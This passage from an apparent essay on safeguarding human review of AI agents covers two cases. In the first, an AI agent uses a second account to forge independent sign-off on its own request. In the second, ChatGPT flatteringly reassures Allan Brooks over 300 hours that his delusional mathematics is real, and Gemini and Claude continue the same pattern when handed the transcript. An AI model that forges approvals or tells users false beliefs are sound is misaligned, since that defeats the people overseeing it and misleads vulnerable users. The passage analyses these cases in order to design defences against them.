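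The agent used the second account to try to forge independent sign-off. If the project had accepted any two approvals from apparent users, the agent could have supplied both. A company with 20 reviewers can prevent this by accepting approvals only from people it has verified and by choosing who reviews each request. Under such a rule, the agent would also have had to persuade a second approver, who might have run the code as the student did.

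This case already ended in a refusal, so the designs could only have made that outcome more secure. The student acted much like a fresh reviewer, and he was the one who noticed the problem. But he had volunteered, and a maintainer without such a visitor would have had to find the fault alone. A test whose result the agent could not influence settled his doubts, but a newcomer without the time or skill to run it would not have had that result.

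### Hundreds of hours with one chatbot

In May 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about mathematics. Over the next 21 days he talked with it for about 300 hours and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Nobody had set out to deceive him. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman examined the full transcript for The New York Times in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). Brooks had written about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. He asked more than 50 times whether the ideas were real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

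Hill had earlier reported on a similar case. Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe after asking ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a simulation. By November 2025, The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.

These cases don't show how many users are at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 560,000 people. But the estimate includes people who were already ill, so it doesn't measure how many false beliefs the chatbot caused. The extreme cases are also consistent with the tiny average effect in the eight-week study of covert persuasion, since the average could be tiny even if a few people were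 highly susceptible.

Brooks asked whether the claims were sound, as a reviewer would, but his only source for an answer was the system that had made them. A reviewer who relies on an AI agent's explanation of its own request is in a similar position.

A time budget would have protected Brooks most directly. He averaged more than 14 hours a day with the chatbot, so a cap of one hour a day would have removed over 90% of the contact and left him time to talk to other people. Limits on length and speed would have done less by themselves. The restricted AI in the 2026 persuasion experiment sent 55 words every 92 seconds, and at that pace a chatbot could still send about 650,000 words in 300 hours.

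A second opinion helped Brooks. He described his theory to Google's Gemini, which had taken no part in the conversation and estimated the chance that it was true at close to zero. He stopped believing the theory soon afterwards. He might have stopped much sooner if he had asked a separate system in the first week.

Hill and Freedman also gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the transcript and let them take over from ChatGPT. Both continued much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined. A newcomer who first reads the whole conversation may therefore lose most of the advantage of being new. Chatbots are trained to continue a conversation, so a human reviewer might resist better. Still, the result is another reason to have a fresh reviewer record a verdict before seeing the earlier discussion.

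If sessions had been unlinkable, the chatbot would have had no memory of earlier chats and would have had to rebuild the shared story each time, which might have weakened the story. But Brooks remembered it and could have pasted it into every new chat. Hiding his name would have changed little, because he supplied all the information about himself that the chatbot needed.

Developers have acknowledged that long conversations are a problem. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. That month it also introduced reminders for users to take a break during long sessions. In October it reported that GPT-5, then its newest model, remained more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, according to its own tests of the model's responses. Anthropic's published instructions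 for Claude describe reminders that the company may insert because the model can lose track of its instructions over a long conversation.

These measures differ from a per-reviewer budget because the user can ignore a suggestion to take a break. A consumer company has reasons not to lock out an adult who wants to keep talking, and a determined user can switch to another chatbot anyway. An employer can set a firm limit for its reviewers and assign the next request to someone else.
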